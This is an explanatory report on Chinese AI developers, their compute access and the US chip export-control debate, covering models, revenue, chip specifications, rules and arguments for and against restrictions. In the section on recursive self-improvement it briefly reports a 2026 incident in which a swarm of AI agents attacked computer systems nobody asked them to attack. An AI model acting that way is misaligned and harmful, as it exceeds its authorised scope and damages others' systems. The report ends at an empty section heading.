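# Chinese frontier AI developers: their capabilities, their access to compute, and the security threat they are said to pose

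## The developers, the chips and the rules

The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.AI (formerly Zhipu), Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and MiniMax build AI models that come close to the best American ones. The US government regards their progress as a threat to national security. Since October 2022 it has tried to hold them back by limiting their *compute*, the computing capacity needed to train and run AI models. Compute comes mostly from specialized chips in data centers, and the American company Nvidia designs most of the best chips. Experts disagree about whether the limits work and whether their benefits outweigh their drawbacks. Much of that disagreement is about facts concerning the models, the chips and the ways around the rules.

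### The companies

Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are internet giants that fund AI with revenue from shopping, advertising and games. The other four are younger companies that do little besides building models. Most of the seven publish at least some *open-weight* models. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and modify it. The leading OpenAI and Anthropic models are closed, which means customers send requests to a server and never receive the weights.

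The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Developer | Owner or main backers | Latest flagship, or model family | Open weights? | Main source of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Founder Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund, High-Flyer; now partly the state | V4.1-Flash | Yes | Paid access to its models |
| Moonshot AI | Alibaba, Tencent, IDG Capital, HSG, Meituan, China Mobile | Kimi K3 | Yes, with conditions for large hosts | Chatbot subscriptions, services to businesses |
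| Z.AI | Public shareholders (Hong Kong) | GLM-5.4 | Earlier GLM-5.3 yes; GLM-5.4 launched as a subscription service | Paid access to its models |
| Alibaba | Public shareholders | Qwen family | Many, not all | Online shopping, cloud computing |
| ByteDance | Founders, staff, private investors | Doubao family; Seedance for video | Mostly no | Advertising |
| Tencent | Public shareholders | Hunyuan family | Some | Games, social media, advertising |
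| MiniMax | Public shareholders (Hong Kong) | M series; Hailuo for video | Mostly yes | Consumer apps, paid access to its models |

DeepSeek's flagship, V4.1-Flash, is smaller than V4-Pro, the model it replaced. The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model* reports that V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters and took over every request for V4-Pro. The new model's license lets anyone use and change the weights. DeepSeek's release list dates the model to September 10, 2026, and an updated version to October 17.

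Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. China Money Network (2026), in *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise*, describes it as the largest open-weight model in the world. Z.AI released GLM-5.4 on November 23 through its subscription for programmers, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026). *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that a much larger model, GLM-5.5, was due the same month and is late.

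Private companies are not clearly separate from the state. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* describes DeepSeek as partly state-owned and without a conventional business model. Moonshot's backers include China Mobile, a state telecom company. State funds and related institutions supplied about a quarter of direct investment in Chinese AI in 2026, according to figures from the research firm Rhodium Group cited in Phoenix's (凤凰网) *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). The state's share was 47% for chips and servers, not counting loans from banks, which are mostly state-owned.

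The developers earn much less from AI than their American rivals. China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026) reports Rhodium's estimates of annualized revenue: about $4 billion for ByteDance, $2.4 billion for Alibaba, $1.8 billion for Z.AI, $1 billion for Moonshot, $800 million for MiniMax and $500 million for DeepSeek. The figure for OpenAI is $40 billion and for Anthropic $65 billion. Zhang Yaqi's (张雅琦) *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%* cites a DeepSeek estimate closer to $1 billion from Epoch AI, a research group that publishes estimates of AI capabilities and chips. The ByteDance and Alibaba figures mainly cover sales of model access, but both companies also profit indirectly. AI brings Alibaba's cloud business more customers, and studios that make short dramas with AI buy advertising on ByteDance's video app Douyin.

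Open weights are part of the reason for the low revenue, since publishing them lets other companies sell access to the same model for less. Zhang gives the example of GLM 5.3 Flash, a smaller Z.AI model sold on OpenRouter, a marketplace where many hosts sell access to the same models. Z.AI listed it at half price on August 26 and published the weights at the same time. A day later there were 12 competing hosts, and by September 15 there were 26, eight of them cheaper than Z.AI. Within 20 days, Z.AI's share of the traffic fell from 88% to 22%. DeepSeek, by the same account, collects only about 8% of what customers spend on DeepSeek models. Moonshot has tried to get around this with a license that requires any company that sells access to Kimi K3 and takes in more than $20 million a year to sign a separate agreement, though it is unclear how Moonshot would enforce that.

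Z.AI used to depend on a steadier business, installing models on the premises of customers such as government agencies, state enterprises and banks. This work brought in 73.7% of its revenue in 2025, but Z.AI found it costly to scale and cut it to 13.5% of revenue in the first half of 2026.

Weak revenue matters to the argument over chips because it also limits these companies, and Washington did not impose that limit. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* forecasts that Chinese spending on AI infrastructure will reach $139 billion in 2026, against roughly $800 billion for American data centers, and attributes the gap to shortages of both money and chips. The two shortages are hard to separate. Tencent's spending, for example, drifted down in 2025 because it could not get the chips it wanted to buy.

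### What the chips do

Training a model means running enormous amounts of text through it and adjusting the parameters after each batch. As a rule of thumb, every parameter in use costs about six arithmetic operations for each token, or word fragment, of training text. Take a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and trains on 20 trillion tokens:

6 × (1 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations

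Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022 and has become the industry's standard for comparison, does at most about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. At 40% of that peak, a single H100 would need about 480 years for the job, and 10,000 of them would need two and a half weeks. A developer with fewer chips can wait longer, train a smaller model or find a more efficient method. It can also test fewer ideas, since experiments use the same chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) says the lesson of the past decade is that more compute builds better models, and estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.AI combined.

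Serving users strains the chip differently, because to produce each token it must fetch the model's parameters from memory, and it performs only about two operations per parameter. An H100 reads about 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so it can read a model with 50 billion one-byte parameters 67 times a second. Memory speed therefore limits a lone user to at most 67 tokens a second. The arithmetic units could produce nearly 20,000, so they are idle more than 99% of the time. Operators narrow the gap by handling hundreds of users' requests in one pass, but each conversation takes up additional memory.

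This is why *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM) matters so much. It consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another and placed beside the processor, so data travels a short distance over a very wide connection. China makes little HBM, and the US restricts its sale to China.

Networking matters because the largest models do not fit on one chip. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 trillion bytes, and an H100 holds 80 billion, so just storing the model takes 35 chips. In training, thousands of chips must exchange results after every step, and slow links between them leave even the fastest chips idle for much of the time.

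The rules and most estimates nevertheless measure only arithmetic, in one of two units. US regulations use *total processing performance* (TPP): a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. For the H100:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

Multiplying by bit length keeps the result from depending on the number format. The H100 runs half as fast with 16-bit numbers as with 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same for both.

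Researchers more often count in *H100-equivalents* (H100e), a chip's peak 8-bit speed divided by that of the H100. For example, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts 60 of Nvidia's older A100 chips as 19 H100e. Both units use "dense" speeds, which are half the speeds Nvidia advertises because they exclude the gain from a technique for skipping zeros.

Four Nvidia chips come up repeatedly in the history of the rules. These are their approximate specifications:

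| Chip | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | H100e | Memory (GB) | Memory speed (trillion bytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 | 4,992 | 0.32 | 80 | 2.0 |
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 1 | 80 | 3.35 |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 0.15 | 96 | 4.0 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 1 | 141 | 4.8 |

Measuring H20s in H100e, as the table does, understates how useful they are to a company with many customers. Nvidia built the chip for China, with arithmetic slow enough to stay under the American limits of the time. It counts as about a seventh of an H100, but its memory is larger and faster, so it can be a good substitute for serving users even though it is a poor one for training.

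Nvidia's chips remain important to Chinese AI developers, although Huawei and others make domestic alternatives. Epoch AI reviewed job advertisements from six Chinese developers for *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* and found that they still rely on Nvidia while exploring domestic chips.

### The rules

Export controls are rules that require a license to send certain goods, software or technology to certain countries or companies, or for certain uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. BIS also claims authority over chips that foreign factories make with American technology, including the Nvidia chips made in Taiwan.

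BIS's *Entity List* names organizations to which no one may send US technology without a license. Huawei has been on it since 2019. Z.AI was added in 2025, according to The Economist's *Chinese AI models are popular. But can they make money?* The main chip rules instead cover any chip above a set performance level, regardless of who in China is buying. Except for the H200 decision, the dates below come from Epoch AI's smuggling report and a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

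- October 2022: BIS began to require a license for sales to China of chips that exceeded limits on both arithmetic and the speed of chip-to-chip links, which caught the A100 and H100.
- October 2023: BIS dropped the test of link speed and set limits on TPP and on TPP per unit of chip area, which ended sales of the A800 and H800, versions with slower links that Nvidia had made for China.
- January 2025: The outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and some model weights, and the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce it.
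- April 2025: The Commerce Department imposed a license requirement on the H20.
- July 2025: Washington lifted the H20 restriction, in practice by agreeing to grant licenses, after which China itself restricted imports of the chip.
- December 2025: President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the proceeds, and BIS changed its licensing policy to match in January 2026.
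- November 2026: A rule in force since November 19 requires a license to supply advanced chips to data centers, wherever they are, that provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP of computing, about 760 H100s' worth, and it formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

Morrison Foerster sees a clear long-term trend toward tighter control, with progress "in fits and starts". The trend may be less clear than that. In April 2025 Washington restricted the H20, and eight months later it agreed to sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's TPP. Rhodium Group dates H200 shipments from August 2026. Three months after that, BIS moved against Chinese companies' use of the same class of chip in data centers abroad. Because the controls have changed this much, anyone describing their effect on Chinese AI has to specify which year's controls they mean.

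The official national security case for the controls has been military from the start. BIS justified the October 2022 rule by saying that China uses advanced chips to build weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to speed up military decisions and to commit human rights abuses. The aim has since come to look wider. Morrison Foerster describes the controls as an effort to deny Chinese companies the compute they need "to develop and deploy frontier AI models for military and civilian purposes", with both economic and military competition between the two countries at stake. *Two Loops* (2026), a working paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, similarly says the rivalry over AI "will shape the global balance of power for decades". DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) gives the reasoning behind this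 view, which is that whoever controls the most advanced AI will probably dominate militarily, economically and technologically. The two aims call for different rules. BIS could in principle keep chips out of weapons programs by restricting only military buyers and their suppliers, but holding back a whole country's AI means restricting ordinary commercial developers too. The November 2026 rule does this by applying to companies according to where they or their parents are headquartered, whether or not they have military ties.

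## The case for denying Chinese developers advanced chips

The best-known advocate of keeping advanced chips from China is Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic. Researchers at several American think tanks take the same side, among them the Council on Foreign Relations, the Hudson Institute and the Institute for Progress, and so do members of Congress in both parties. Their argument has five steps:

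1. The most capable AI will decide which countries have the military and intelligence advantage.
2. Compute is the scarcest of the things needed to build it.
3. The US and its allies control the supply of compute.
4. China cannot soon make enough of its own.
5. Denying China chips, and the machines that make them, therefore buys time.

Steps 2 and 3 are claims of fact. Step 4 is a forecast that evidence about factories can test. Step 1 is a prediction about systems that mostly do not exist yet. Step 5 depends on the other four steps and on a judgment that the time gained is worth the lost sales and the added friction with China.

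Anthropic has a commercial interest in denying Chinese developers advanced chips, because Chinese open-weight models compete with its own. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University made this point in remarks reported by Stan (2026) in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. This is a good reason to check the company's facts, but people with no models to sell also argue for denying Chinese developers these chips.

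### Why a lead would matter

The fullest statement of the case is Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that sets out two scenarios for the year 2028. Its most concrete example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026. Mythos can find software vulnerabilities and chain them into attacks without human help. With access to it, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese developer had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure before anyone had fixed those bugs.

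Anthropic expects the same pattern in other military uses. It reports that the Chinese military already buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Because new capabilities arrive as software, a government could deploy them within weeks. The paper also warns that capable AI could do much of the surveillance and repression that authoritarian governments have always needed large numbers of people to carry out.

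David Feith of the Hudson Institute made a similar case to the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026. In *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) points to Israel's strikes on dozens of Iranian military and nuclear leaders in one night in 2025, and to the drones that Ukraine launched from deep inside Russia against strategic aircraft. These are good examples of what precise, partly automated warfare can do, but weaker evidence that the advantage goes to whoever has the best general-purpose model, since neither Israel nor Ukraine was a leader in building such models.

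Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, argues against Amodei that a higher benchmark score does not produce drones, because someone still has to mine the minerals, build the factories and train the units. Supporters of denial know that China is strong in these areas. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee that China's manufacturing and defense industrial base is more than twice America's, and its shipbuilding capacity more than 200 times. But Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, concludes that China could therefore make better use of powerful AI once it had it. If industry matters this much, an American lead in models may not be decisive, but Chinese parity could still be dangerous.

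### Why supporters focus on compute

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the American edge rests only on compute. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire judges that China equals or surpasses the US in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. Chhabra adds that China installed more than 400 gigawatts of net generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the US. China is short of chips, however, and the need for them is growing quickly. By McGuire's figures, the compute used in a leading training run has risen 4.2-fold a year since 2018. At that rate, a developer that had just enough compute for a leading run would need almost 18 times as much for one two years later.

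A common objection is that scarcity forces Chinese developers to find more efficient methods. Anthropic accepts that they are inventive, but argues that efficient methods multiply the value of compute rather than replace it. A better training method also helps a rival with more chips, once the rival learns of it, and finding such methods takes compute.

Chinese models are close to the American ones even though Chinese developers have far less compute. Either compute matters less than supporters of the controls believe, or the developers get help that the official supply of chips does not capture. Anthropic gives the second explanation, saying that Chinese developers keep up by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and practicing *distillation*, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports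 that the company said in July 2026 that unauthorized distillation was helping Chinese rivals close the gap rapidly. The danger is that this explanation can turn any Chinese success into an argument for tighter controls. It can be tested, though, because the gap between the models should widen if Washington closes these routes.

### Who controls the supply, and for how long

The US shares control of compute with Taiwan and the Netherlands. Taiwan's TSMC makes Nvidia's chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuits. US coordination with the Netherlands since 2019 has kept those machines out of China, which Feith calls the clearest success of the controls. He thinks chipmaking equipment may be the most important issue, because chips give China compute today, while the machines would let it make its own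 chips for years.

Controls on older equipment are much looser. Feith told the senators that Dutch and Japanese suppliers still sold China tools, parts and servicing, and that American firms used loopholes, such as exporting from their plants abroad. China can also retaliate. In 2025 the Commerce Department wrote a rule that would have extended the Entity List to companies at least half-owned by a listed one, but the administration shelved it after Beijing threatened to retaliate. So step 3 holds only as long as the allies cooperate and Washington is willing to accept some retaliation.

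On step 4, McGuire argues that China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, is stuck at the "7-nanometer" generation of manufacturing, which Nvidia last used for the A100 in 2020. Feith cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei will make only 1% to 2% as much AI computing capacity as the US in 2026.

Critics reply that the controls push China toward self-reliance. Feith answers that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American controls, and Anthropic notes that Beijing's big chip programs began years before the controls did. These arguments are convincing about the government, which wanted its own chips anyway, but less so about private companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance. Those companies might have kept buying from Nvidia if they could, leaving Huawei with fewer customers.

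### What the time is for

Anthropic puts the current American lead at "at least several months" and believes that tighter controls and a crackdown on distillation could extend it to 12 to 24 months by 2028. China then wouldn't match that year's best American models until 2029 or 2030. In the meantime, democracies could repair their software, strengthen their militaries and set the rules for how countries use AI. Anthropic's paper cites an estimate that, under tighter controls, America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector, but it does not show how that ratio would produce a lead of one or two years.

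Views differ on whether a long American lead would make the world safer. Anthropic expects an overwhelming American advantage to deter aggression. Bauschard worries that it would convince Beijing that its time to act was running out, and cites a warning from FP Analytics that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan before the advantage became permanent.

### When AI builds AI

A newer argument for the importance of even a short lead rests on *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. Developers have used models to write code for years. In the full version, models would build their successors without human researchers. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes this as not yet possible but perhaps near. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly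 because of its growing ability to build more AI.

Automated research could turn a lead of months into a decisive one. Suppose, as a made-up example, that it lets a developer work four times as fast, and that an American developer gets there six months before a Chinese one. In those six months, the American developer makes progress that would previously have taken two years. If the Chinese developer has as much compute, it then speeds up too and stays six months behind, but the capability gap is four times as large as before. If it has less compute, it can run fewer AI researchers and experiments, so it also falls more than six months behind. This is what Anthropic means when it writes that "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage".

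The example holds only if the speedup is large and the follower cannot copy the leader. Rhodium Group leaves open whether full self-improvement would give the front-runner a decisive lead or play out gradually.

Amodei also uses recursive self-improvement to argue for slowing down. One reason he gives is a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He thinks an extra year or two of safety work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster. But he also argues, in a passage that Bauschard discusses, that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead. If they slowed more, Chinese projects would pull ahead. Those projects might lose control of their AI, and if they kept control, they could "militarily dominate democracies".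 On this view, each month that chip controls add to the lead gives American developers another month for safety work.

Amodei (2026) turns this into proposals for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30. One is a mandatory wait before a new frontier model can help build the next. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the proposed wait is 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version and delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. In the worst case, where each wait holds back the American frontier by its full length, three waits would delay it by six to nine months, which could erase today's lead but not a two-year lead.

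Part 2 rejects stopping or pausing AI development, in part because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". It recommends seeking an agreement with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei answers the fear that caution would hand China the lead by arguing that the US has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

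The chip controls don't oblige American companies to use their lead to work on safety, which is the argument's weak point. The companies could use it to move faster instead. Amodei proposes pairing the controls with domestic laws, so his argument depends on Congress passing both.

### Where supporters disagree

Supporters of chip restrictions disagree about which chips to deny. President Trump has ruled out sales of Blackwell chips, the Nvidia generation after the H200, but approved sales of the H200 itself. Chhabra and McGuire opposed H200 sales. Feith would go further, and praised the brief ban on the H20 because that chip is useful for running AI at scale. The right cutoff depends partly on the threat. A ban on fast chips may hinder the training of new models, but it does less to stop China from running existing models for millions of users or soldiers.

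Supporters in Congress want to fix some of these limits in law. Amodei was already appealing to both parties in January 2025, when he co-wrote The Wall Street Journal's *Trump Can Keep America’s AI Advantage* (2025). Feith describes the main bills as notably bipartisan:

| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Write limits on chip exports into law and make the Commerce Department notify Congress before it approves sensitive licenses |
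| MATCH Act | Press allies to match US limits on chipmaking equipment, and use US authority over foreign-made tools if they refuse |
| Remote Access Security Act | Extend export-control law to chips rented over the network |
| Chip Security Act | Require chipmakers to build in ways to detect and prevent smuggling |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Identify foreign companies that distill American models without permission, and share information about the threat |

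Amodei's November essay backs the AI Overwatch, MATCH and Chip Security bills. The BIS rule of November 2026 already restricts remote access, but a later administration could withdraw it more easily than Congress could repeal a statute. *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (Scissors and Wong, 2026) argues against trusting the executive branch to act alone, and accuses Washington of "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes for China to exploit".

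Feith and Amodei disagree more deeply about the goal. Feith wants America to "innovate aggressively at home" and keep China from overtaking it, and does not propose slowing down, while Amodei wants a lead partly in order to slow down. In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, Amodei argued that if the two countries were evenly matched, almost nothing would stop either from pushing ahead. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that he would now support a pause if it were verifiable, global and included China. This is softer than the position in Part 2, which called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

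Others see the controls as leverage. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the US should threaten to throttle China's progress to get both countries to slow down. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's hope of locking in a lead. Anthropic believes China will negotiate more seriously about safety when it is well behind, but China has less reason to sign an agreement that keeps it there.

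The early signs of whether cooperation can survive tighter controls are mixed. Stan reports that China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". The White House took steps that same month toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but this was two months before the US restricted remote access, so it is not evidence that cooperation can survive such controls.

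## The case against the restrictions

Opponents of the restrictions have little in common. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wants to sell chips to China so that the world keeps building AI on American technology. The Chinese government condemns the restrictions but has also told Chinese companies not to buy chips that Washington was willing to sell them. Some researchers and commentators doubt that a lead of a few months is worth defending.

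### Selling chips to keep China dependent

Huang made the fullest case for sales in April 2026, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argues that Chinese developers will get compute one way or another, so American policy mostly affects whose chips they use. Moving software to another maker's chips takes a lot of time and money, and Huang compares Nvidia's position to that of x86 and Arm, processor designs that are hard to displace because so much software depends on them. By his count, half of the world's AI developers are in China. As long as they work on Nvidia chips, the models they publish will run best on those chips, which gives a company in the Middle East that wants to use one of the models a reason to buy American hardware.

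If the US cuts Chinese developers off from American chips, they will tune their models for Huawei's chips instead, and those models will help sell Chinese hardware abroad. Huang told Patel that a DeepSeek model released first for Huawei's chips would be "a horrible outcome for our nation". Huawei would also gain the revenue that Nvidia gave up. In June 2025, Tom's Hardware quoted Huang warning that if America stays out of China, "Huawei has got China covered, and Huawei has got everybody else covered."

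David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, made a more cautious version of the argument. He wanted to keep the best chips out of China but sell the H20, which he called "deprecated", to take customers from Huawei (Lowe, 2025, *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*). In September 2025 he wrote that chipmakers must be free to sell "the American technology stack", meaning the chips, software and models that an AI service runs on, abroad with security requirements (Inside Trade, 2025, *White House adviser*). Michael Kratsios, the White House technology policy chief, has said it would be "a really, really big problem" if most countries ran on a stack that wasn't American, according to Kharon. This is an argument for exporting to the rest of the world, and it supports sales to China only if Huang is right that the spread of Chinese models abroad would also spread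 Huawei's chips.

In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, Huang (2026) says that America should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country. So he doesn't propose to treat China like any other customer either, and he disagrees with Chhabra, McGuire and Feith mostly about older chips, though even the H20, one of those older chips, is good at serving users.

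Patel objected that Tesla and Apple sold excellent cars and phones in China for years, and Chinese companies overtook or matched them anyway. Huang answered that programmers can't switch brands as easily as drivers can. Earlier in the interview, Patel had pointed out that Anthropic runs its models on Google's and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's. Huang replied that this takes a lot of work. It does, but a company with enough money and engineers can do it. Alibaba and ByteDance have plenty of both, so the largest Chinese buyers are probably the least likely to stay dependent on Nvidia.

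It is also unclear what dependence would do for American security. When Patel asked how American hardware would stop a Chinese developer from launching cyberattacks with a model as capable as Claude Mythos, Huang said, "There's no guarantee either way." Rhodium Group describes the case for sales as a bet that China's dependence will turn into strategic leverage. That leverage would be a credible threat to stop selling, but the threat weakens each time Washington carries it out, because customers who have been cut off once will look for another supplier.

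### Does a sale replace a Chinese chip or add to the total?

Much of the argument depends on whether Huawei can make enough chips to meet Chinese demand. Suppose Chinese companies want a fixed total of a million chips, Nvidia's and Huawei's chips are equally good, and Huawei can make only 300,000. If Nvidia sells them the other 700,000, Huawei loses no orders and China's supply more than triples. If Huawei could make the full million, the same sale would take those orders away from Huawei and add nothing to China's supply. The argument for denial is strongest in the first case, and the dependence argument is strongest in the second. Both could be right at different times, since Huawei may be short of capacity today but will build new factories only if it expects orders.

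Huang believes China is already close to the second case. He told Patel that the computing capacity Anthropic used to train Mythos is "abundantly available in China". In his view, cheap and plentiful electricity makes up for weaker chips because Chinese companies can run more of them. He also called 7-nanometer chips "essentially Hopper", the Nvidia generation that includes the H100. But the A100, Nvidia's own 7-nanometer chip, is only about a third as fast as the H100. In the same interview, he put American compute at "100x more than anywhere else in the world", which is hard to reconcile with China having all the compute it needs.

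Patel's best reply was that no particular amount of compute is "enough". More compute trains a better model and runs more copies of an existing one, and a million AI hackers are more dangerous than a thousand. Huang thinks this reasoning leads to absurd conclusions, since it could also be applied to memory chips or electricity. Patel noted that the US does restrict some of the equipment for making advanced memory. So both sides accept that some limit is necessary, but Huang would set it much higher.

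### The companies' interests

Nvidia has a large financial interest in selling to China. Huang valued the Chinese market at $50 billion for 2026 (Advisor Perspectives, 2025). The license requirement on the H20 had just forced Nvidia to write down $5.5 billion of inventory (Dyos, 2025, *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*). By October 2025, Huang was saying that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero (Ma, 2025, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*). He attributes this to American policy, but both governments contributed, since by then Washington had agreed to license the H20 again and Beijing had told Chinese companies not to buy it.

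At a Senate Banking Committee hearing in December, Senator Elizabeth Warren said that Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang had spent years raising the company's profits "by putting America's national security at risk" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang conceded at the hearing that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*), though he says that Nvidia has complied with the law.

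Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers, so it has the opposite interest. Huang briefly lost his job in November 2026 over an affair with an executive of a company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers. Sacks said at the time that "safetyist" groups funded by Anthropic were celebrating just before Anthropic's stock market debut. He argued that Huang's removal would concentrate the market, because Nvidia is the main funder of open models. His remarks appear in *Was Jensen Taken Out Over Open Source?* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article that clearly sides with him. The article also reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards and chip export controls. Anthropic says the group can't use the money to influence elections.

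Sacks offers no evidence that Anthropic had anything to do with Huang's fall. But the competitive interest is real, and Huang had complained about it to Patel months earlier, asking why one layer of the AI industry should lose a whole market to benefit another. Nvidia's claims about how much compute China already has, and Anthropic's claims about how dangerous Chinese models are, deserve less weight until someone without a stake confirms them.

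### Beijing's position

The Chinese government regards the restrictions as an attempt to contain China's development as a whole. The day after BIS issued the remote-access rule in November 2026, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called it "typical economic coercion" and accused the US of suppressing China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion": Chinese foreign ministry* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, but also asked for a return to consultation.

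Some of Beijing's language is standard diplomacy, but its basic description of the rules is close to what their American supporters say. Anthropic wants to keep Chinese developers one to two years behind, and the November rule applies to those developers whether or not they work with the military. The two sides mainly disagree about whether fear of Chinese military power justifies slowing China's commercial AI, and Beijing treats the security argument as a pretext.

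China's answer to the restrictions is self-reliance, and Chinese commentators tend to be optimistic about it. In *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, an essay on the state of AI and its governance, Zhou (2026) reports a common industry view that the main limit on AI computing is shifting from chips to electricity. That would favor China, which is adding power plants far faster than the US. But Feith told the Senate that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly described the shortage of advanced chips as the major constraint on their ambitions.

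Other Chinese analysts accept that the restrictions do harm but play down its importance. The telecom analyst Xiang Ligang said in late November that the gap between the best American and Chinese models "could persist for quite some time" because large training clusters are expensive. But Xiang also thinks China could match or beat the US at making AI cheap and widely available. Tao (2026) reported the remarks in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, along with an official estimate that more than 700 million people in China had used generative AI by June. If wide use matters more than having the best model, a ban aimed at frontier training leaves much of the important competition untargeted. It would still cause trouble, because serving hundreds of millions of people also takes a lot of chips.

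### Why Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20

In July 2025, Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 in China again. Two weeks later, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip contained "back doors" that would let someone locate it or shut it down remotely. Nvidia's chief security officer answered that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". By September, Beijing had ordered Chinese companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips. Sacks cited that order as a reason to loosen the rules, according to Benzinga's *White House AI Czar David Sacks Warns Washington Must Let US Chipmakers* (2025).

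The regulator published no proof of a back door, but its suspicion had some basis, because members of Congress were proposing to make chipmakers build in location checks to catch smugglers. Washington faces a trade-off, because better tracking of its chips will make Chinese buyers trust them less and weaken the dependence that Huang hopes for.

Beijing had other reasons to reject the H20, which it had less cause to publicize. H20 sales took orders away from Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer. The supply was also unreliable, as Washington's reversals that year had shown. And Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said on television that the US aimed to sell China enough chips for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology, which gave Beijing a strong reason to refuse.

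Beijing's refusal is a setback for those who hope to make China dependent on imported chips, because China must be willing to buy them. But it also gives their argument some support, since Beijing would have had less reason to turn the chips away if they did no harm to Huawei. Chinese officials seem to believe, as Huang does, that Nvidia's sales slow the growth of a Chinese alternative.

Beijing has not fully ended Chinese companies' reliance on American chips. Some companies were planning to use the more powerful H200 to serve users when deliveries stopped. Ma Jihua, another analyst quoted by Tao, expects that a long halt would speed up the move to domestic chips. The companies that use the chips and the government that wants to replace them have somewhat different interests, which is easy to miss when people talk about what "China" wants.

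### The *Qiushi* essay

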